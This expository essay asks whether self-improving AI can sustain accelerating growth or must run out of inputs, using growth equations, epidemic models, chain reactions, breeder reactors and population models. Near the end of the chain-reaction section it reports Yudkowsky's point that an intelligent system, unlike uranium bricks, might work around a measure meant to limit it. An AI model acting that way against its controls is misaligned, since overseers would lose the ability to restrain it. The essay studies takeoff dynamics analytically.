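# Can Self-Improving Intelligence Keep Growing, or Must It Run Out of Inputs?

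## The question and the four ways an input can be limited

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next. In the classic statement of the idea, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so Good argued that this machine could design a better one, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

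Good's argument considers only the machines' ability and leaves out what they use while designing, such as electricity, chips, experiments, text to learn from, and months of time. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry but declined to guess what principles later machines would devise. Without knowing those principles, nobody can say what building the tenth or hundredth machine would require. An explosion might start as Good reasoned and still stop early because some input ran short.

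In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) restated Good's reasoning as numbered premises and found that it depends mostly on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because greater intelligence does not always bring greater skill at design, or because returns diminish. As an example of diminishing returns, Chalmers describes a 10% gain that yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%, because the product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … converges.

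Chalmers also adds that the explosion follows only "absent defeaters", meaning events such as a war or a decision to stop. A shortage of resources could count as a defeater, or it could show that the machines never had the capacity in the first place. Chalmers allows either reading in a footnote and says the choice matters little to his paper, but it matters a great deal for the question of inputs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's "unquestionably" because an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if something the process depends on becomes a bottleneck.

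Writers disagree about how much the term "recursive self-improvement" should cover. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that some people apply it to any process in which a model's abilities help produce better models, while others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or that runs without people. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the broad sense, which includes cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. This sense is useful because it leaves the outcome open. Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for the stronger possibility that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in inputs from outside the loop, such as human researchers or chips.

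### The growth law

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, like the water in a bath. A flow is an amount per unit of time, like the rate at which water comes out of the tap. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs later become its inputs. For self-improving AI, the stock is the ability of the systems, A, and the flow is the rate at which that ability rises, dA/dt. This is a feedback loop because the rate depends on the ability the systems already have.

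An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues combine elasticities by multiplying those along each path of the loop, then adding the results for all the paths. Suppose that software which trains models 1% more efficiently makes the models 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capable models speed up software research by 0.8%. That path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If better software also directly makes further improvement easier, with an elasticity of 0.3, the total is 0.7.

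Let the total stay constant and call it p, the growth exponent. The result is the growth law

dA/dt = kA^p

where k sets the pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(p−1), and the three regimes follow from it:

- **p below 1:** the growth rate falls as A rises. A keeps growing, but ever more slowly relative to an exponential. At p = 0.5 it grows as the square of time.
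- **p equal to 1:** the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially.
- **p above 1:** the growth rate climbs with A, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. From a starting level A₀ the wait is A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1)).

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table sets k so that the first doubling takes one year in all three cases.

| Time taken, in years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
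|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd doubling | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 3rd doubling | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5th doubling | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 10th doubling | 22.6 | 1.00 | 0.044 (16 days) |
| First ten doublings together | 74.8 | 10.0 | 3.31 |
| Infinitely many doublings | never complete | never complete | 3.41 |

Growth in the p = 0.5 column never stops, but a thousandfold rise takes 75 years, compared with 10 at p = 1 and a little over 3 at p = 1.5. Diminishing returns of this kind slow growth without setting an upper limit.

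Real elasticities need not stay constant. Their total can be above 1 this year and fall below 1 later as some input grows scarce, which produces only a temporary spurt. Growth also need not follow a power law. Ord, who writes the exponent as r, considers the general case dA/dt = f(A), where the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. A reaches infinity at a finite date only if that integral is finite. If f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, and A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date. So rising growth rates are weaker evidence of a finite-date explosion than the power law suggests.

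The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure A. In Ord's chess example, the usual Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so programs that improve linearly in Elo (p = 0) improve exponentially on the basic measure (p = 1). But taking the logarithm doesn't change whether A reaches infinity at a finite date, because if A passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm.

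### What a date with infinity means

The word "singularity" has caused some confusion here. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings from the literature, including accelerating change, self-improving technology, Good's intelligence explosion, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and the midpoint where growth begins to slow. Only one means literally infinite progress, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who think that plausible.

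Models that reach infinity at a finite date are nevertheless common in the survey. Some economists reject such models for this reason. Hakenes and Irmen, whom Sandberg discusses, required that knowledge neither become infinite at a finite future date nor vanish at a finite past one. Under the growth law, only p = 1 meets both requirements. Sandberg replies that nobody should expect such a simplified model to hold forever. Newton's and Einstein's equations of gravity also produce infinities, which physicists take as signs that the theory no longer applies there. Ord interprets growth models the same way, concluding that some unmodelled factor must take over before the date of the infinity.

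A model that fails late can still be very useful. In the p = 1.5 column, the thousandfold mark comes 39 days before the infinity, so a forecaster whose curve failed at that point would have correctly predicted the thousandfold rise. A 1960 formula for world population failed much earlier. It predicted that the population would reach infinity on 13 November 2026, but actual growth departed from the curve around 1993 according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and as early as 1970 according to Sandberg. Neither formula identifies the factor that takes over when the curve fails.

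### Four kinds of limit

A *depletable stock* is a fixed quantity that shrinks as it is used. A fire in a pile of dry wood spreads faster as more of the pile burns, until most of the wood is gone. The fire then shrinks and goes out instead of settling at a high level. Epidemics can end the same way as they use up the people who can still catch the disease, and nuclear chain reactions as they use up fissile atoms.

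A *fixed factor* does not grow either, but using it does not deplete it. In a restaurant kitchen with one oven, a second cook adds many meals and a sixth adds very few, until meals per evening level off at what the oven can bake. The oven can bake just as many the next evening. A better method, such as using trays that stack, raises the number again without a new oven. Land is a fixed factor in farming, and a given set of chips is one in AI research. How much a fixed factor limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A kitchen that can fry what it used to bake is less limited by its oven.

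A *ceiling* is the highest level that a growing quantity can reach under given conditions. A pupil who scores 50 out of 100 on a spelling test can at most double the score. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues note that a kernel, the small program that carries out a core calculation on a chip, can at most double its efficiency if it already runs at 50%, whereas other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude. Ord lists ceilings at many levels. Training data may lack what a skill requires. The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm, and the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. The highest ceiling is on what intelligence itself can achieve, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could lose an unbalanced game. Raising one of these ceilings, for instance with a new kind of chip, does not raise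 the others.

The last limit is a *minimum time per step*. A baker feeds sourdough starter flour and water, then waits some hours for it to double. Extra flour does not shorten the wait. The starter keeps growing as long as the baker keeps feeding it, but never faster than one doubling per feed. This limit therefore caps the speed of growth but not the level. In the p = 1.5 column, suppose that each turn of the loop doubles A and that no turn can take less than a month. The first eight doublings take as long as before. The ninth would have taken 23 days but now takes a month, as does every doubling after it. Instead of reaching infinity, A then grows exponentially, by a factor of 4,096 every year.

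More than one of these limits can act on the same process. Ord thinks it plausible that the minimum time would take effect first, turning an accelerating curve into a very fast exponential, and that a ceiling would later flatten the exponential.

### How knowledge might supply inputs

People who expect knowledge to overcome scarcity often have several different effects in mind, and the effects do not work against the same limits.

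Using knowledge does not consume it. Any number of cooks can follow the same recipe at once, a property that economists call nonrivalry. Research therefore cannot use up the ideas it draws on, but it can still use up physical inputs, just as the cooks use up flour.

Knowledge can also stretch a resource. An engine that needs half the fuel can do twice the work on a tank, but the tank still empties, and efficiency can only improve so far. Sandberg describes a 1979 model by Taagepera that links population, technology and nonrenewable resources, in which the outcome depends on when societies learn to recycle. If the resources run low first, population levels off and then probably declines. If recycling arrives in time, faster-than-exponential growth continues until it reaches another limit.

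Turning something useless into a resource adds a new stock, whereas efficiency only makes the old one last longer. Uranium was used for little more than colouring glass and glazes until physicists learned to split its nucleus. Growth may come to depend on a series of such discoveries. In a model of growing cities by Bettencourt and colleagues, also in Sandberg's survey, growth accelerates towards infinity, meets a resource limit and would collapse unless an innovation resets the limit. Each reset delays collapse for less time than the one before, so the innovations have to come faster and faster.

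Existing knowledge also affects how easily new knowledge is found, which is the feedback in the growth law. Earlier discoveries may make later ones easier by supplying tools, or harder by using up the easy finds.

Finally, knowledge earns money, which buys inputs. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable models raise the output of an economy, or the revenue of one firm, which then pays for more computing power and data to make the next models more capable. They consider it self-evident that this loop already operates inside AI companies. The loop can add chips, whereas better software only gets more out of existing ones. But more money can't raise a spelling score above 100 or eliminate the time it takes to build a chip factory.

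### The two answers

One answer is that self-improving intelligence must run out of inputs. Runaway processes such as fires and epidemics depend on finite inputs, and AI research depends on chips, electricity, data and time. Expansion into space would only delay the limit because, as Sandberg notes, the volume that anyone can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth in the use of matter must eventually outrun it. On this view, the acceleration is the lower half of an S-shaped curve, and a faster start means that growth begins to slow sooner.

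The opposite view is that self-improving intelligence, unlike a fire or an epidemic, produces its own inputs. Research produces knowledge, which is not used up when applied and which leads to more knowledge, more efficient use of materials and money for more machines. Physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, but that limit is remote. Sandberg puts it at around 10^43 bits for a one-kilogram system one metre in size. On this view, any shortage that could finally stop the growth lies far beyond the range of abilities that people are arguing about.

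## Growth that uses up what it feeds on: logistic curves, epidemics and chain reactions

### Exponential growth with crowding

Take a dish holding N bacteria that divide at a steady average rate. The population grows at dN/dt = kN, which is the growth law with p = 1. Now suppose the bacteria get in one another's way. Each has about N neighbours to compete with, so competition across the whole dish rises with N². If c measures the growth lost to each encounter, the equation becomes

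dN/dt = kN − cN²

While N is small the second term hardly matters and growth looks exponential. The two terms balance when N reaches k/c. Calling that level K turns the equation into its usual form:

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/K)

This is the logistic equation. The population adds the most bacteria per day when it is half of K, then levels off towards K, which gives the curve its S shape. If the population starts at N₀, its size at time t is N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1)e^(−kt)).

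The table shows a population that starts at 1% of K and would double every day without crowding. The last column shows the same population with a ceiling ten times higher.

| Population, as % of K | No crowding | Ceiling at K | Ceiling at 10K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Day 3 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Day 5 | 32 | 24 | 31 |
| Day 7 | 128 | 56 | 114 |
| Day 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 506 |
| Day 14 | 16,384 | 99 | 943 |

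On day 3 the three populations are within about 7% of one another, so ordinary measurement error would hide whether the ceiling is low, high or absent. The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about where the curve will end. The population with ceiling K reaches half its ceiling after 6.6 days, and the one with ceiling 10K does so after 10.0 days, so a tenfold higher ceiling delays the midpoint by only a little over three days.

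Ord models the end of an intelligence explosion in the same way, subtracting from the growth rate f(A) a damping term g(A) that starts near zero and eventually catches up with it. The damping could represent one of the ceilings he lists, or the burden of an AI system's own size and complexity, which could stop growth before the system reached any kind of perfection. The S-curve also changes shape if the underlying growth is faster than exponential. With p = 2 and the same crowding factor, dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K), and growth is fastest at two thirds of the ceiling instead of half, so the acceleration lasts longer and the slowdown is more abrupt.

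In the logistic equation, the population stays at K indefinitely, which makes sense only if the food is continually replenished. Bacteria given a single supply of food would eat it and then starve.

### Epidemics

An epidemic uses up the people it can infect, much as a population uses up the food in a dish that nobody refills. Kermack and McKendrick's *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927) mentions two common explanations for why epidemics end: no one is left to infect, or the germ has become less virulent. It shows that an epidemic can also end while there are still people to infect and the germ is as virulent as before.

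They divided the population into three groups. Susceptible people can still catch the disease, infected people can pass it on, and removed people have recovered or died and can do neither. Everyone starts out equally susceptible and one infection makes a person completely immune. The original model lets infectiousness and recovery vary over the course of an illness, but the best-known version holds both rates constant. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model*, write it as three equations, where S, I and R are the shares of the population in each group:

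dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect each day if everyone they met were susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. New infections depend on the product SI because each one requires an infected person to meet a susceptible one.

An infected person stays infectious for 1/γ days on average and, if everyone else is susceptible, infects β/γ others. This ratio is the basic reproduction number, R₀. If the infectious period averages five days (γ = 0.2) and β is 0.4, then R₀ is 2, and infections at first double about every three and a half days.

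As the disease spreads, infected people increasingly meet others who have already had it. Once the susceptible share has fallen to S, each infected person infects only R₀S others on average. Infections peak when that number falls to 1, at S = 1/R₀. With R₀ = 2, half the population is still susceptible at the peak. From then on, as Kermack and McKendrick explain, an infected person is more likely to recover or die than to infect somebody else.

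The epidemic continues past the peak because many people are infected at that moment, and they go on to infect others, though fewer than one each. To find the total, let z be the share of a population of N people who ever catch the disease. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* has a short derivation. The zN people who catch it transmit it R₀zN times between them, counting transmissions to people who have already had it. Spread at random over the population, that comes to R₀z per person. When events fall at random with an average of m per person, a share e^(−m) of people receive none. The people who receive none are the ones who escape the disease, so 1 − z = exp(−R₀z), or

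z = 1 − exp(−R₀z)

This is the final-size equation. It has no simple algebraic solution, but you can soon find z by guessing a value, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. For R₀ = 2, starting from z = 1, the guesses run 0.865, 0.823, 0.807, 0.801 and settle at 0.797.

| R₀ | Infected at one time, at the peak | Ever infected by the peak | Infected after the peak | Total ever infected |
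|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.4% | 9% | 9% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 33% | 25% | 58% |
| 2 | 15% | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 3 | 30% | 67% | 27% | 94% |
| 5 | 48% | 80% | 19% | 99.3% |

The total never reaches 100%, because exp(−R₀z) is above zero for any finite R₀. An epidemic therefore ends before it has used up its resource, susceptible people, and a mild one leaves most of them uninfected. It ends because those who remain are too thinly spread among the immune for the disease to keep going.

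Kermack and McKendrick expressed the condition for an epidemic as a threshold population density instead of a reproduction number. They found that when the density starts only slightly above the threshold, the epidemic lowers it to about the same distance below. The R₀ = 1.1 row shows the same result, with equal numbers infected before and after the peak. They also pointed out that when a population is near its threshold, a small rise in infectiousness can cause a large epidemic where there had been none.

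The final size depends only on R₀, not on how fast the disease spreads. If people passed it on twice as quickly and recovered twice as quickly, the epidemic would end in half the time and infect just as many people. Ord calls the time taken by one turn of a feedback loop its *generation time*, a term he borrows from the study of populations, diseases and chain reactions. In this model, a shorter generation time makes an epidemic faster but not bigger.

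Real epidemics follow the model only roughly. Kermack and McKendrick compared it with weekly plague deaths on the island of Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906. Deaths rose to a peak of around 900 a week and then fell, much like their calculated curve. But fleas spread the plague among rats, and Kermack and McKendrick listed five assumptions needed to apply the equations, none of which strictly held. They warned against drawing conclusions about the actual rates.

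Nguyen and colleagues tested a more recent case, the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, which spread largely unchecked. They had proved that in the basic model the share of people infected after the peak can never exceed 29.8%, a maximum reached when R₀ is about 2.15. For Manaus they estimated an R₀ of 2.3, which implies that about 29% were infected after the peak, and antibody surveys suggested 30%. This match is less impressive than it looks, because the same R₀ also implies that 57% of the city should have caught the disease by the peak and 86% by the end, whereas the survey figures are 36% and 66%. The wave peaked earlier than it should have in a population that mixes evenly. This could be because people avoided one another, or because the disease spread first among those with the most contacts.

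### Chain reactions

In a fission chain reaction, a neutron strikes the nucleus of a fissile atom, such as uranium-235, and splits it. The split releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these split more atoms, while others escape through the surface or hit atoms that absorb them without splitting. The *multiplication factor* is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. Physicists write it as k, but it is unrelated to the k in the growth law.

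When k is below 1, every chain dies out. But a few atoms are always splitting spontaneously, and each starts a chain that averages 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) fissions. Activity therefore settles at 10 times the spontaneous rate when k is 0.9, and at 1,000 times when k is 0.999. At k = 1 the material is critical, and chains on average neither grow nor shrink. Above 1, the number of fissions multiplies by k in every generation. Engineers can raise k by adding material so that a smaller share of neutrons escapes, by compressing the material, or by removing neutron absorbers.

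A chain reaction that keeps doubling would use up nearly all of a kilogram of uranium-235 in 80 doublings. The kilogram contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms. If one fission causes two, those two cause four, and so on, the total after 80 doublings is 2.4 × 10²⁴ fissions. Each doubling in a bomb takes around a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second. The last ten produce 99.9% of the fissions and therefore of the energy.

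This is why the first bombs wasted most of their fuel. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Little Boy and Fat Man* (2014), only about 1.38% of the 64 kilograms of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb fissioned. In the Nagasaki bomb, about one of the 6.2 kilograms of plutonium fissioned, or roughly 16%. Both reactions stopped because the energy from the last few generations heated the core until it flew apart, not because the fuel ran out. As the atoms spread out, more neutrons escaped between them and k fell below 1. If the Hiroshima core had held together for about six more doublings, it would have fissioned completely. Bomb designers gained a little of that time by surrounding the core with a heavy layer called a tamper, whose inertia slowed the expansion.

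Enrico Fermi's team had produced a much gentler chain reaction on 2 December 1942. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) retells the story from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. The team stacked bricks of uranium and graphite in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers, so before completing the 57th the team inserted wooden rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Then they drew out the last rod in stages. Each time, the neutron count rose and levelled off, as expected for a pile with k below 1. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted, "The trace will climb and continue to climb. It will not level off."

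He was right. The count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, until the team shut the pile down. They had raised k only to 1.0006. They understood the reaction and chose to stop it while the pile was intact and almost all the uranium remained.

The pile grew slowly because a small share of its neutrons arrived late. About 99.4% of the neutrons from a fission are *prompt*, meaning they appear at once. The other 0.6% are *delayed*, because they come from fission products that break down some seconds later. Fermi's pile had a k of 0.9946 from prompt neutrons alone, so it could not grow without waiting for the delayed ones. Yudkowsky notes that if prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. A shorter generation time can therefore make growth about 1,200 times faster at the same k.

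### Copies that do not improve

Epidemics and chain reactions both need to pass a threshold to grow, R₀ = 1 for an epidemic and k = 1 for a chain reaction. An epidemic eventually falls back below its threshold by using up its stock of people to infect, while a bomb does so by losing density long before its stock of fuel is gone. The size of the stock is therefore a poor guide to where the process will stop. A disease with an R₀ of 2 infects 80% of the people it could have infected, whereas the Hiroshima bomb fissioned little more than 1% of its uranium.

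Neither process improves from one generation to the next. A neutron in the eightieth generation is no better at splitting atoms than one in the first, and the epidemic equations assume that the germ never changes. (Real pathogens do evolve, and breeder reactors make new fuel, but the models leave both out.) People set k by arranging the uranium, and contact between people sets R₀. Once the process is under way, using up the stock or spreading it out can only lower the growth rate. Growth in these models is therefore exponential at best, with p equal to 1. Even a nuclear explosion is exponential growth with an extremely short generation time. Good's intelligence explosion depends on each machine being a better designer than the one before, and neither model includes that kind of improvement.

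### The multiplication factor as a model of AI

Yudkowsky nevertheless uses the pile to explain what is at stake in self-improving AI. He calls k the "return on investment" for neutrons and asks what the return is when an AI invests its thinking in becoming better at thinking. In a footnote, he says he is not arguing by analogy but starting with a simple process before turning to a complicated one. He then sets out three possible answers.

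When k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". On many computing problems, steady gains in performance require exponentially more work, so an AI that does w units of work may gain only log(w). Reinvesting that gain barely helps. With w = 1,000, the first gain is 6.908 (using natural logarithms), the second is log(1,006.908) = 6.915, and later gains are hardly any larger.

If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while many clever people reinvested what they produced, and in this view AI would join that process and gradually speed it up. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson.

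A prompt k far above 1 produces an "intelligence explosion". Evolution did not need exponentially more time for each new step in human intelligence, and people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so its growth should be much steeper than ours.

Some of this applies well to AI research. A feedback loop there could be too weak to sustain itself and still be very useful, just as a nuclear pile below the critical point multiplies the activity it starts with. Suppose that each improvement, whether made by human researchers or by AI, makes AI better and so leads to an average of k more improvements of the same size. With k = 0.5 the researchers achieve twice as much as they would have alone, and with k = 0.9 ten times as much, but progress dies away if they stop working.

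Yudkowsky also applies the distinction between prompt and delayed neutrons to AI. He calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, for instance by rewriting its software or getting more servers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. If these quick improvements could sustain growth only when combined with new factories, AI would advance at the speed of factory construction. Chicago's pile similarly ran at the speed of its delayed neutrons because its prompt neutrons alone could not sustain the reaction.

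The pile's suddenness carries over less well to AI. Yudkowsky first told the story in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), a blog post written during a debate with Hanson, where he stressed the enormous difference between a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006. But that difference is enormous only because neutrons go through generations so quickly. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. If one turn of the AI research loop took a month, that would be 96 years, and nobody would notice when it crossed the threshold. A monthly loop with k = 1.5 would double in under two months. For AI to take off as abruptly as a pile can, its research loop would have to pass the threshold by a wide margin or have very short generations.

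*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) attributes the abrupt advance of nuclear weapons to a new source of energy that happens to be vastly more concentrated. Nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. Chemical explosives were chain reactions too, so this jump is not further evidence that a chain reaction in AI would arrive suddenly. Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the change in energy source.

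A single number k also cannot describe growth with p above 1, the kind that most distinguishes an intelligence explosion. In a pile, every constant k above 1 gives exponential growth, and a larger k only shortens the doubling time, so "combustion" and "explosion" would differ only in speed. For p to exceed 1, k would have to rise or the generation time would have to shrink as the AI improved. Better AI might well do both, but k could also fall as researchers used up the easier discoveries. The comparison with a pile doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

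Yudkowsky acknowledged part of this problem in 2008. He wrote that the same software improvement can't be applied to the same line of code repeatedly, so an AI has to invent something new each time, and its growth would not be as smooth as a nuclear pile's. He thought one could still ask what the average multiplication factor was. That average is hard to measure because discoveries differ so much that there is no common unit for counting them. He added that economists seemed not to study where discoveries come from. In the exchange printed in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson pointed him to a body of work on that subject, and Yudkowsky withdrew the remark.

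Fermi, by contrast, could calculate k before he built the pile. One reader of the 2008 post objected that the story was about a correct prediction from a precise theory, and so gave no reason to expect an explosion in a field without one. Yudkowsky takes the lack of a theory as a reason for caution. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, a character argues that stacking uranium bricks must be safe because every process of that kind eventually reaches a limit. Another replies that a bullet's speed has a limit too. The Hiroshima bomb supports the reply, since its chain reaction stopped with nearly 99% of the fuel left and still released as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT. A process can therefore have a limit and still be dangerous. But the example doesn't help locate the limit for AI, because the bomb's reaction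 stopped when the hot metal physically expanded.

Yudkowsky himself identifies a more basic difference between a pile and an intelligent system. If someone pushes a cadmium rod into a pile, the bricks do not push it out or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons. An intelligent system pursuing a goal may do something similar, and so may the company that owns it. He concludes that the growth of such a system is more a problem for economics than for physics, since economists routinely study how people respond when an input becomes scarce. A company short of chips can buy more or write software that needs fewer.

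## Growth that raises its own ceiling: breeder reactors, evolving pathogens and human population

### Breeder reactors

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which is fissile, meaning it can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which usually absorbs a neutron without splitting. The atom then decays within days into plutonium-239, which is also fissile, so physicists call uranium-238 *fertile*. A reactor that contains uranium-238 therefore makes new fissile atoms as it uses up others.

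Let C be the number of new fissile atoms a reactor makes for each one it uses. Engineers call this the conversion ratio, or the *breeding ratio* when it exceeds 1. A starting stock of N fissile atoms yields CN new ones, which yield C²N more, and so on. If operators recover all the new fuel and every atom used splits, the total number of fissions is

N + CN + C²N + … = N/(1 − C)

for C below 1. Ordinary power reactors have a C of around 0.6, which would stretch the stock to 2.5N. A C of 0.9 would stretch it to 10N. At C = 1 or more the sum has no limit, and the reactor can run until it has no uranium-238 left to convert. Natural uranium holds about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, so the new limit is roughly 140 times the old one. No value of C can raise it further.

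C differs from the multiplication factor k, which is exactly 1 in a reactor at steady power. One neutron per fission keeps the chain going, and C depends on where the others go. For the reactor to break even, each fissile atom used must release two neutrons, one to split the next atom and one to convert an atom of uranium-238, plus enough to cover losses. Uranium-235 in a slow-neutron reactor releases barely two per atom used, counting atoms that absorb a neutron without splitting. Plutonium struck by fast neutrons releases more, so most breeder designs use fast neutrons.

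Breeding is slow even when it works. If C is 1.2 and a reactor uses up the equivalent of its first fuel load every three years, it gains a fifth of a load in that time. It therefore needs 15 years to accumulate the fuel for a second reactor. Breeders remain rare, partly because mined uranium has stayed cheap enough that few operators need the extra fuel.

### How a disease persists

In the basic epidemic model, infection uses up susceptible people and nothing replaces them. Births can replace them. Suppose that a share μ of the population is born each day, all susceptible, and the same share dies. The equation for the susceptible share becomes

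dS/dt = μ − βSI − μS

The disease can now settle at a steady level, where each infected person infects one other and births add susceptible people as fast as infection removes them. The infected share is then about (μ/γ)(1 − 1/R₀). With an R₀ of 2, five-day infections and 70-year lives, this is about one person in 10,000. A town of 10,000 would average a single case, and the disease would soon die out by chance. Before vaccination, measles persisted only in cities of at least several hundred thousand people. In smaller towns, it died out and returned only when travellers brought it back.

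Fading immunity refills the pool of susceptible people much faster than births do. If immunity lasts a year on average, the same disease infects about 0.7% of people at any time, some 70 times as many as births alone would sustain.

Viruses can also evolve to evade immunity. Influenza changes enough that manufacturers update the vaccine every year, and in late 2021 the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus reinfected many people who had recovered from earlier variants. Births add susceptible people whether or not the disease is spreading, but here the spread itself helps create them, because every infection gives the virus more chances to mutate. Evolution cannot add people, but it can make the same person susceptible repeatedly. The limit is then the whole population rather than the people who have never had the disease, much as breeding shifts the limit from uranium-235 to uranium-238.

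### Cohen's model of population and carrying capacity

People can increase their food supply by clearing land, breeding better crops and building irrigation canals, so a larger population may be able to feed more people. An environment's *carrying capacity* is the largest population it can support indefinitely. Malthus expected population to grow to this limit, while his contemporary Condorcet expected human ingenuity to raise it.

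In 1995 the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen combined the two ideas in a pair of equations, which Miller, in *Population growth and the earth's human carrying capacity*, sets out with Cohen's own numbers:

dP/dt = rP(K − P)

dK/dt = c dP/dt

P is the population, K is the carrying capacity, and r is a constant that sets the pace. The first equation is the logistic equation with its constants arranged differently. In the second, the carrying capacity changes by c people for every person added. If c is 0.5, adding two people raises the capacity by one. DASIL, a data-analysis lab at Grinnell College, gives the example of doctors who cure diseases better when more of them work together, which could push c above 1. If c is negative, each extra person damages the resources everyone depends on.

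Capacity at any time is K = K₀ + c(P − P₀), where K₀ and P₀ are the starting values. Substituting this into the first equation gives

dP/dt = rP[(K₀ − cP₀) − (1 − c)P]

If c is below 1, the bracket falls as P rises and reaches zero at

P = (K₀ − cP₀)/(1 − c)

The population follows an S-curve up to this ceiling. If c equals 1, the last term vanishes, capacity exceeds population by a fixed amount, and the population grows exponentially at the rate r(K₀ − P₀). If c is above 1, each new person widens the gap between capacity and population. Growth then approaches r(c − 1)P², which is the growth law with p = 2, and the population in the model becomes infinite at a finite date.

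In every column of the table, the population starts at 1, the capacity starts at 2, and r is set so that growth begins at 1% a year.

| Population | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 1 | c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 100 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Year 200 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 13.8 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 3 | 11 | none | none (infinite in year 256) |

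A small difference in c near 1 completely changes the eventual outcome, but the last three columns are still close together after a century. At c = 0.99 the ceiling would be 101, instead of 11 at c = 0.9. The starting room for growth, K₀ − P₀, is 1 here, and the population eventually grows by 1/(1 − c) times that room. The breeder formula applies again because filling one place creates c more places, filling those creates c² more, and so on.

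Cohen expected c to vary. In the version he compared with history, c = L/P, so each additional person adds less capacity as the population grows. The capacity is then K₀ + L ln(P/P₀), and every doubling of the population adds about 0.69L to it. While P is below L, c exceeds 1 and the gap between capacity and population widens, which speeds up growth. Once P passes L, the gap narrows and growth slows until the population catches up with its capacity.

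With the values that Miller reports, the population starts at 252 million in year 0, only 789,000 below capacity, and L is 3.7 billion.

| Population, billions | c | Capacity, billions | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14.7 | 0.25 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 0.65% |
| 3.7 | 1 | 10.2 | 0.96% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 13.0 | 0.75% |
| 12 | 0.31 | 14.5 | 0.38% |
| 15.5 | 0.24 | 15.5 | 0 |

The model's growth rate peaks at a population of 3.7 billion, close to where the real rate peaked, but Cohen chose L to fit the historical record, so the match is not a successful prediction. The model's peak rate is also less than half the real maximum of about 2% a year. Its population levels off at about four times L, so L is not the ceiling, although Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, suggest interpreting it as the maximum possible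 population.

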